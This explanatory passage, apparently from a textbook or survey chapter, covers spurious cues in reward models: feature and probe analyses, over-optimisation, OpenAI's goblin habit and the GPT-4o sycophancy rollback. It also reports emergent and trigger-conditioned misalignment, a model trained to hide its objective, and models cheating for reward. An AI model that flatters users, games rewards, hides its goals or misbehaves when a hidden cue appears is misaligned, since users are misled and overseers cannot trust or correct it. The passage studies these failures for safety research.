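Adebayo and colleagues also had 200 people rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

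| Participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warned about possible cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, the explanations lowered the spurious network's rating only to the middle of the scale. Participants rejected the network only when they had both a warning and concept scores. These scores measure how strongly the output depends on a concept the user has defined, so the user must already have the cue in mind.

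*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues after all, and proposes a measure for comparing them. For text, Adebayo and colleagues cite experiments in which a method's success depended on the task and the cue. Maps of an answer's words seem best suited to cues that appear at a specific place in the text, such as "kill", and less suited to length and tone, which are spread across the text, more like the blurred background.

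### Features in preference data

The individual numbers inside a network, called activations, are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* has an encoder that turns the activations into values for a large set of learned features, with nearly all the values zero, and a decoder that rebuilds the activations from those values. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activations, so the features have to capture regularities in the data, and researchers don't have to name the features in advance.

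In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used this method to study how the two answers in a preference pair differ. They converted each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. The autoencoder represented each difference with about four of its 32 features. GPT-5 then read five pairs in which a feature was strong and wrote a short description of that feature. A smaller model labelled 300 other pairs using only the description, and the researchers dropped the feature if the labels didn't match the feature's values.

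Finally, they estimated how each feature affected people's choices, while controlling for length:

P(first answer preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β is the effect of interest. Without the controls, the estimated effect of a feature such as "uses headings" would also include the effect of length.

Across seven datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A handful of readable features thus accounted for about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. Adding the prompt to the embeddings didn't improve the predictions, possibly because the answers already implied the important details.

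The search found a cue that few people would have thought to test. In the Community Alignment dataset, the source of the COMMUNITY data described earlier, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by an estimated 34 percentage points. Hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain this, because three quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on these pairs might also penalise sustainability where it is relevant, though the study didn't test this.

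The researchers also found that on LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, and the winning answer was often unsafe. They reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores stayed about the same. Those pairs had therefore contributed heavily to the model's preference for unsafe answers. Users had chosen those unsafe answers, so this was a fault in the labels rather than a shortcut.

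The embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model, so the features describe the data rather than the inside of any reward model. Embeddings are also unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, and the researchers removed questions with objectively right answers, so the method can't show how much a cue matters relative to correctness. In their own search for features, Verhoeven and colleagues came closer to the reward model by taking embeddings from the language model on which their reward models were built. They point out that only controlled edits to a reward model's internal representations could establish causes.

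### Removing features from a reward model

Other researchers have trained autoencoders on a reward model's own activations. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an early example, looked for the features most responsible for raising or lowering the scores given by a 7-billion-parameter model. The team used those features to write a "jailbreak" answer by hand, so a behavioural test can check what they found inside the model.

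Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, removed features to see whether a reward model's preference for formatting would weaken. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and then remove the formatting marks without changing the words. They measured how much and how consistently each feature's value rose with the formatting, and selected the ten features with the largest and steadiest rises. While the reward model scored an answer, they set those features to zero and replaced the model's activations with the decoder's reconstruction.

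Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. Overall performance stayed about the same, so the models must have lost accuracy on other comparisons. This pattern would result if the models had become less sensitive to formatting but no better at recognising correct answers.

Rebuilding the activations also changes the score by itself. The autoencoders were trained on activations from the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and preference training had since altered the activations. Even in the ten earliest layers, where the rebuilt activations were most accurate, rebuilding alone moved the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points. A shift that large could reverse many close comparisons. It matters less if both answers' scores move together, which experimenters can check by rebuilding the activations without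 removing any features and comparing the new rankings with the original ones.

Sun and colleagues searched only the first ten layers because the rebuilt activations were much worse in later ones. They found most of the formatting features in layers 1 to 3 and concluded that models encode formatting early. But their search could not have found any in the later layers. Markdown marks are also unusually easy to detect, and flattery or a confident tone may take more layers to compute.

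Sun and colleagues needed pairs that isolated formatting before they could find the formatting features, so their use of an autoencoder starts from a suspected cue. *BiasReducer* (2026) goes further and trains chosen features to follow length, sycophancy and confidence, because a sparse autoencoder doesn't otherwise determine which feature will represent which attribute. Lengthening and shortening the same answer then shows which direction of the length feature means "longer". *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) intervenes on neurons instead and tunes how many to change for each of five known biases.

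A person who reads the descriptions of all the features and removes the ones that look irrelevant is relying on weak evidence. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), people gave randomly chosen features an average of only 52.8 out of 100 for interpretability. They also tended to name a feature's topic, such as politics, and overlook a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. Someone relying on such labels could remove a useful feature or keep a spurious one.

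### Features for good and bad answers

Some features seem to represent the evaluation itself. *SparseRM* (2025) searched Gemma-2-9b-it for features that separate preferred from rejected answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It reports that four of the ten strongest features concern whether a statement is correct, including one described as "WRONG, untrue remarks".

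Other features in the ten were described as "Negation or disagreement" and "Concluding or summarizing statements", and these could be responding to wording. A true answer to a question about a popular myth often denies the myth, so a feature that responds to "no" and "not" would separate true from false answers fairly well without tracking truth. To tell whether a feature tracks truth or denial, researchers would need questions where the false answer contains the denial.

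*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model built on such features and labels each one positive or negative according to its correlation with human preferences. One positive feature responds to text about privacy, respect and responsible communication. The correlation doesn't show whether the feature tracks ethical conduct or ethical vocabulary, since an answer can mention privacy while violating it.

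Length can produce the same ambiguity. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compared 1,000 pieces of reasoning that earned a high reward with 1,000 that earned a low one, and the high-reward texts were longer. A feature that is stronger in them might represent good reasoning or only a complete solution. Comparing texts of equal length and completeness would help separate the two.

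A direction inside a model can affect the model's behaviour and still track particular words. For example, Zhang and colleagues found single words that push Qwen3.5-4B towards refusal.

### Probes that learn the dataset

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether they carry particular information. Training the probe doesn't change the model. Researchers have proposed using probes to detect harmful requests because probes take little compute and often score above 98% on held-out examples.

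*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested such probes on other datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B learned to separate the harmful requests in ForbiddenQuestions from the harmless ones in Alpaca, a set of instructions. It was 99.4% accurate on held-out examples from those two sets and 94.6% accurate on Dolly, another harmless set. But it labelled nearly all the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench as harmless, with accuracies of 0.5% and 0.4%. The probe may have learned to tell questions from instructions, which would lead it to group harmful instructions with the harmless ones in Alpaca.

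As the first of several controls, Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It scored between 84% and 100% on the same kind of held-out examples, so a high score on them doesn't require understanding meaning. But this doesn't prove that the probes used the same words.

They then had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Another set of rewrites kept the harmless meaning but changed the phrasing. The table shows how often probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set classified AdvBench requests correctly.

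| Model | Original, harmful | Harmless, same structure | Harmless, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three quarters or more of the harmless requests that kept the original structure, and far fewer after rephrasing, so they had clearly learned something about phrasing. A fuller test would also rephrase the harmful requests, because a probe that classifies every unfamiliar sentence as harmless would do well in the last column. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, so alarming words affected them too.

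*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) systematically tested probes on unfamiliar data. It used 18 datasets of harmless prompts, harmful requests and attempts to manipulate a model, training each probe on 17 of them and testing it on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets. For Qwen-3.5-2B, it fell from 0.998 to 0.829.

Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could predict their labels by identifying the source. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source from autoencoder features 96.6% of the time. But some of the fall in AUC may have occurred because omitting a dataset can remove the only training examples of one kind of attack.

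To find features that depended on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full probe, w, with its weight when one dataset was missing, w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾. The feature's *retention* is the lowest value of this ratio:

r = minᵢ (w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w)

If a feature's weight falls from 2 to 0.06 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.03, and that dataset supplied nearly all of the feature's apparent value. If a shortcut is defined as a feature with retention below 0.5, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama and 44% were on Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure changes with the cutoff, from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

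A probe that performs better on new datasets isn't necessarily detecting harmfulness either. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short text after each user's request and read the model's activations at the end of that text. The table shows how this changed the average AUC on held-out datasets, in points out of 100.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
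|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +1.29 | +0.07 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.61 | +0.76 |
| An instruction to classify the input as A or B | +3.61 | +2.71 | +1.18 |
| An instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +3.23 | +0.59 |

Asking for a meaningless classification into A or B helped about as much as naming the property of interest. David and Fomin conclude that the format produced most of the gain and don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness. Naming the real classes did help when the probe had to keep false alarms to 1%. On Llama, the instruction to read carefully had little effect on average but lowered the AUC on one dataset from 83 to 63.

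### Information the model has and information it uses

Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. Suppose a reward model's last layer holds two numbers, a for correctness and b for length, and the score is 2a. A probe can read the length perfectly from b, but b has no effect on the score. Similarly, the actor in CoinRun no longer used the critic's estimates after training.

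Researchers test whether a model uses the information by changing it and watching the output. They can set a feature to zero, remove a direction from the activations, or copy in the value from the other member of a counterfactual pair. In the example, changing b leaves the score at 2a, so the model doesn't use b.

A null result is harder to interpret when a model stores the same information in two places. Suppose a third number, c, also records length, and the score is 2a plus whichever of b and c is larger. Length now raises the score, but setting b to zero changes nothing because c still has the value b had. The experimenter would have to set both to zero to see the effect of length.

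When Fomin removed all 14 shortcut features, the probe's AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts caused the poor performance on new datasets. This intervention tested which features the probe used. Testing whether the language model itself relies on those features when it refuses requires changing its activations while it answers.

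Interventions can also do damage unrelated to the feature, so they need a control. Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the source dataset, and accuracy on omitted datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed it by about 0.02 points, so deleting 16 directions does not by itself explain the fall. The directions that identified the dataset apparently also carried information about harm. The effect ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset to a loss of 34.4 on another, so deleting such directions is risky as a general remedy.

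### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Most of these experiments involve cues that the experimenters planted or already suspected. An *auditing game* tests whether investigators can find something they don't know about. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 in which researchers looked for a language model's hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes how training had given the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One was that reward models rate recipes more highly when they contain chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Further training taught the model to hide these beliefs, so asking it about them would be a poor way to find them.

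*Diff Mining* uses this model to test a method based on *logits*, the raw scores a language model gives each possible next token. The method compares logits before and after training to find the tokens whose scores changed most, much as Christian and colleagues compared Llama with Gemma. For the audited model, these tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another of the false beliefs. "AI" was also near the top, which pointed to the theme that all 52 beliefs shared.

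An investigator still has to follow up on these tokens. "Chocolate" doesn't show whether the model expects a reward or a penalty for it, or that the belief concerns recipes. The researchers could match tokens to beliefs because they had the full list of 52, which an auditor would not have. An auditor who noticed "chocolate" could ask the model for recipes and count how often it added the ingredient. The beliefs about chocolate and Kotlin were also relatively easy to find because each has a distinctive word. A learned preference for longer or more confident answers might slightly change the scores of many common tokens without putting any near the top of the list.

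## What happens when a learned value is optimised and reused

Engineers use a reward model to select answers or to train a policy. Both uses change the answers it scores. High-scoring answers become more common, and so do answers with unusually large amounts of whatever the model rewards, including any spurious cue. Optimisation therefore shifts the distribution towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data.

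### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n answers and engineers keep the one with the highest score. Suppose a reward model scores answers by their quality q and by a cue c, such as length:

score = q + 0.5c

Among the policy's answers, quality q and cue c are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score, q + 0.5c, therefore has variance 1 + 0.5² = 1.25. Answers with score s have an average quality of s/1.25 = 0.8s and an average cue of 0.5s/1.25 = 0.4s. As the score rises, the average cue rises half as fast as the average quality, however many answers there are to choose from.

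| Answers to choose from | Score | Quality | Cue | Change in q − c² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.69 | +1.03 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 1.12 | +1.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 1.45 | +0.97 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.44 | 1.72 | +0.66 |

If the cue is harmless, the damage is small. The highest-scoring of 100 answers has a quality of 2.24, compared with 2.51 if the score had measured quality alone, and quality keeps rising as the number of answers grows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They show that the gain in score from selection is split between true reward and noise in proportion to their variances, which here are 1 and 0.25.

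Quality levels off if it has an upper limit. An answer to an arithmetic question, for example, can't be more than fully correct. Suppose quality is capped at 1, so that the 16% of answers that would have exceeded 1 are set to exactly 1. Going from 100 to 1,000 answers then raises the chosen answer's average quality only from about 0.94 to 0.96, while its average cue rises from about 2.0 to 2.8. If the cue even slightly reduces quality, choosing from more and more answers will eventually make the chosen answers worse.

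A harmful cue can also lower the true value even when quality has no upper limit. Suppose readers dislike answers that are unusually long or short, so that an answer's true value is q − c². The last column of the table shows the change in true value relative to a single random answer. Quality grows in proportion to the score, but the penalty from the cue grows with the square of the score. The true value peaks when there are about 50 answers to choose from, and by 10,000 it has lost more than 40% of its gain. The score rises throughout, so an engineer who watched only the score would miss the decline.

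### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall, which they call over-optimisation. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of true quality. They generated 100,000 comparisons, labelled them with the gold model, and used them to train smaller *proxy* reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score.

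They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which expresses how far a policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the original policy. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

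Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, and this β is unrelated to the β in DPO. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting point at d = α/β. Since the KL divergence is d squared, all the benefit is gone when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

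The worked example with a harmful cue gives a curve of nearly the same shape as the measured ones, because the expected quality of the best answer grows roughly in proportion to d. This doesn't prove that harmful cues produced the measured curves. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy scoring answers unlike its training data, and they give length as an example. Longer answers might always be better in the training data, but optimisation can then produce answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

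Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Penalising KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Using a gold model as the standard is also a limitation, because any cue it rewards is counted as true quality in the experiment.

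Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also described DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced gold scores. Smaller models, and models allowed less KL divergence, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the training objective for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have worsened it.

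The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a result that, for a broad class of methods like best-of-n, true quality inevitably rises at first and then declines. This pattern must also depend on how the proxy relates to true quality, since quality in the worked example never declines when the cue is harmless.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the newest study to measure how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. It used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The study trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used each to choose among up to 8,192 answers to 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached.

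That peak grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. There were statistical grounds for preferring √log M to log M only with the larger proxies. Under either formula, returns diminish steeply. If the peak were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

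Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, σ is the spread of true reward among answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. If p is 1%, the logarithm is 4.1 with 3,000 comparisons, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 165 answers. With 300,000 comparisons, it is 8.7, or the best of about 16,000.

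The theory assumes that every answer's true reward is independent of every other's, so it includes no shared features or spurious cues. In the theory, the gain is limited only by how little information M comparisons provide. A spurious cue could lower the gain further, so engineers shouldn't use the formula to decide how much optimisation is safe.

### The goblins

A reward can also teach a policy a habit that nobody intended to reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern.

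At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to be playful and enjoy the world's strangeness. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response with this personality as without it. The instructions probably explain some of that difference.

To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to compare answers generated for the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and others containing neither. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions increased in answers given with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion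 in answers given without them.

These differences were measured, but the published account doesn't say how large they were. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin", because answers that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Counterfactual pairs, in which an equally playful image replaces the goblin, would show whether the reward model gave higher scores for the goblin itself.

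Because the two rates rose together, OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's ordinary behaviour. This is the most natural reading, but another part of training could have raised both rates. Retraining the model without the Nerdy reward would settle the matter, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

OpenAI also proposes a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mention creatures, and creatures become more common in the model's outputs. Engineers then use some of those outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. OpenAI's evidence includes a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, which found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", along with suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 launched without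 the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

The search found the words in the data, but OpenAI gives no figure for how much they contributed. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of such creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

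### The GPT-4o rollback

The goblins were mostly harmless, but a year earlier a change in OpenAI's rewards had coincided with a more serious shift in GPT-4o's behaviour. After an update released on 24 and 25 April 2025, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

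OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

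Training could encourage flattery even if the primary reward has no fault. Suppose the primary reward subtracts 1 for flattery and user ratings add 2. If the primary reward has a weight of 80% and user ratings 20%, flattery changes the total by −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, so training discourages it. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the change is −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, so training encourages it.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not publish measurements of how much each change contributed. If users did rate flattery highly, the ratings were a faulty reward that the model learned correctly. The model would have taken a shortcut only if users had wanted something else that flattery happened to accompany.

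The account of the company's tests is better supported. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. User trials like this one rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same sort of signal that the update had added to training. They can't reveal that a model is exploiting the ratings, because that makes the results look better.

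### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Creature metaphors spread from one personality to the rest of a model's conversation. More harmful behaviour can spread further. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour changes how a model answers unrelated questions.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests of the same kind. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful answers to these questions. The rate of harmful answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1, while weaker models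 were hardly affected.

The training examples contained no scores or preference pairs, so this experiment measures how the model behaves rather than how it evaluates things, but it still bears on how widely a learned value might spread. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

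Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so more often, but they did not show the same broad misconduct as the insecure-code models. The insecure-code models still refused most openly harmful requests, so the fine-tuning had not simply removed their safety training. Fine-tuning on insecure code also led to broad misconduct in a model that had never had safety training.

### Misconduct that needs a cue

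The wording and format of a question affect how often such a model misbehaves. When questions asked for answers formatted as Python code, every insecure-code model that Betley and colleagues tested gave harmful answers more often, including some models that had seemed unaffected.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that adding harmless training data can hide the problem. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained poison, and the rest were safe. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard questions. But when they replaced "road trip" with "fishing trip" in a message from a bored user, 8.7% of the answers were harmful. The table shows their results with insecure code.

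| Model and training | Cue in the test | Harmful answers without cue | Harmful answers with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Answer as a Python string | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Answer as a Python string | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Answer as a Python string | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Question framed as teaching material | near 0% | 7.1% |

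The 0.41% is about ten answers in 2,400, so ordinary chat after the harmful training removed most of the problem even with the cue present. The teaching result suggests that an innocent reason for the code doesn't always prevent harm, although the same training had almost no effect on GPT-4o.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit harmful examples by changing its behaviour either everywhere or only where certain features are present. Ordinary chat data are inconsistent with the general change. But they contain no coding templates, so they produce hardly any error signal against the link between those templates and the misconduct, which is another case of underspecification.

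A model can learn to link harmful behaviour to a cue even when its training data contains no ordinary examples. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three open models only on harmful medical advice, always with an instruction to write the answer between start and end tags. On unrelated questions, 12.2% to 22.8% of answers were harmful with that instruction, compared with 0.0% to 1.0% without it. The separation was weaker for financial advice, where one model gave harmful answers 40% of the time with the instruction and 16% without it.

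For one model, reworded instructions still worked about half as well as the originals, and Saxena concludes that models respond to the meaning of the cue instead of its surface form. But the rewordings kept the names of the tags, and in a second test, where the cue was a phrase about looking like a duck, all the variants contained the word "duck". The model may have reacted to these shared words. Separating the two explanations would require a paraphrase that shares no distinctive words with the original cue.

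Dubiński and colleagues also describe a more realistic case from 2025, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat for reward during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misconduct on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misconduct remained on tests where the models acted as agents, so chat tests alone would not have detected it.

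### Personas or distance from the training data

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that models learn about different kinds of characters from ordinary text, and that harmful fine-tuning strengthens the internal features for bad ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used sparse autoencoders to compare four open models before and after such training, and found that features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation had become stronger. Adjusting single features made normal models give harmful answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to their original rate of harmful answers. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination.

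*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a similar set of internal directions from models before any harmful training. This matters because directions found only in a misaligned model could be a result of the misconduct rather than its cause.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far 822 test prompts were from the harmful training data in the original model's activations, then compared this distance with how harmful the answers were after training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Before training, the correlation was only −0.07. Changing the format of the training data while keeping the content cut the misconduct by an average of 52.5%.

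Different kinds of harmful training do not always change a model in the same direction. Training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice produced similar changes, with a similarity of 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For bad medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made its misconduct worse.

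The correlation of −0.73 comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so it overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any single prompt. In three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to say something harmful. The results on different directions are stronger evidence, and they count against a single "evil" persona that every harmful dataset activates.

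There could be several persona features, with different datasets strengthening different ones. A question's distance from the training data helps predict whether it will get a harmful answer, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code leads to praise for Nazis. A persona feature could explain the kind of misconduct, while the prompt's similarity to the training data could determine how strongly that feature is active. Li and colleagues found no relation between distance and harmful answers when they gave a model a bad persona through instructions, so a persona acquired in training would have to work differently from one a user asks for.

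### Training on another model's outputs

The goblin habit could spread through fine-tuning data because engineers reuse what models write. It had distinctive words, so a filter could find it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a trait that is harder to filter out. The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code to make it misaligned, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

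## Methods for preventing or removing shortcuts

Remedies for shortcuts may change the training data, the loss, the model's internal representation or the prompts used in training. Ordinary preference pairs don't show which feature was intended, so each remedy has to get that information from somewhere else.

### Adding pairs that separate the cue from quality

In *counterfactual augmentation*, engineers edit existing answers and train on the results. They can damage the intended feature, for example by inserting an error, and label the original as better. They can also change only the cue, for example by adding headings, and label the two versions as equally good. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives CROME as an example of strengthening intended features and RRM as an example of weakening cues.

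RRM works without a list of cues by treating two answers written for a different prompt as tied, since neither helps with the current prompt, even if one is longer or friendlier. Lu and colleagues retrained RRM on 70,000 preference pairs and tested it on RewardBench. For a 9-billion-parameter model, overall accuracy rose from 83.2% with ordinary training to 85.9% with RRM, but accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 81.0%. For a 2-billion-parameter model, safety accuracy fell from 83.2% to 68.9%. One plausible reason is that stock refusals read much the same whatever the prompt, so RRM may teach the model to treat refusing as a matter of style. Lu and colleagues also had to adapt RRM to a training formula that doesn't allow ties, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

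*Tie training*, the remedy proposed by Moya and colleagues, leaves the loss unchanged. Engineers collect pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in the cue, choose the "winner" of each pair at random, and mix these ties into the ordinary data. Suppose a share α of the pairs is ordinary, and the cue's average squared difference is v in the ordinary pairs and t in the ties. If the cue is uncorrelated with the intended feature, the linear approximation used earlier multiplies the cue's weight by

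αv / (αv + (1 − α)t)

In dataset A from the section on preference data, correctness had a weight of 0.8 and length a weight of 0.6. If 30% of the pairs are ties whose lengths differ by 2, the factor is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 4), or 0.37, so the weight on length falls to 0.22 while the weight on correctness stays at 0.8. If the better answers later turn out to be the shorter ones, the expected margin is 0.19, compared with −0.04 without ties.

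The random labels leave the weight on correctness intact. A model that can't predict which answer will win does best by giving both the same score. Because the two answers differ only in the cue, the model can equalise their scores only by reducing the cue's weight. Penalising all large weights would also shrink the weight on correctness.

When the cue and the intended feature are correlated, ties also move the weight on correctness towards the value it would have without the cue. In dataset B, it would fall from 1.07 towards 0.8. If the answers in a tie are not quite equally good, the random labels slightly reduce the weight on correctness. For example, if the squared difference in correctness averaged 0.1 across the ties, dataset A's weight would fall from 0.8 to 0.77.

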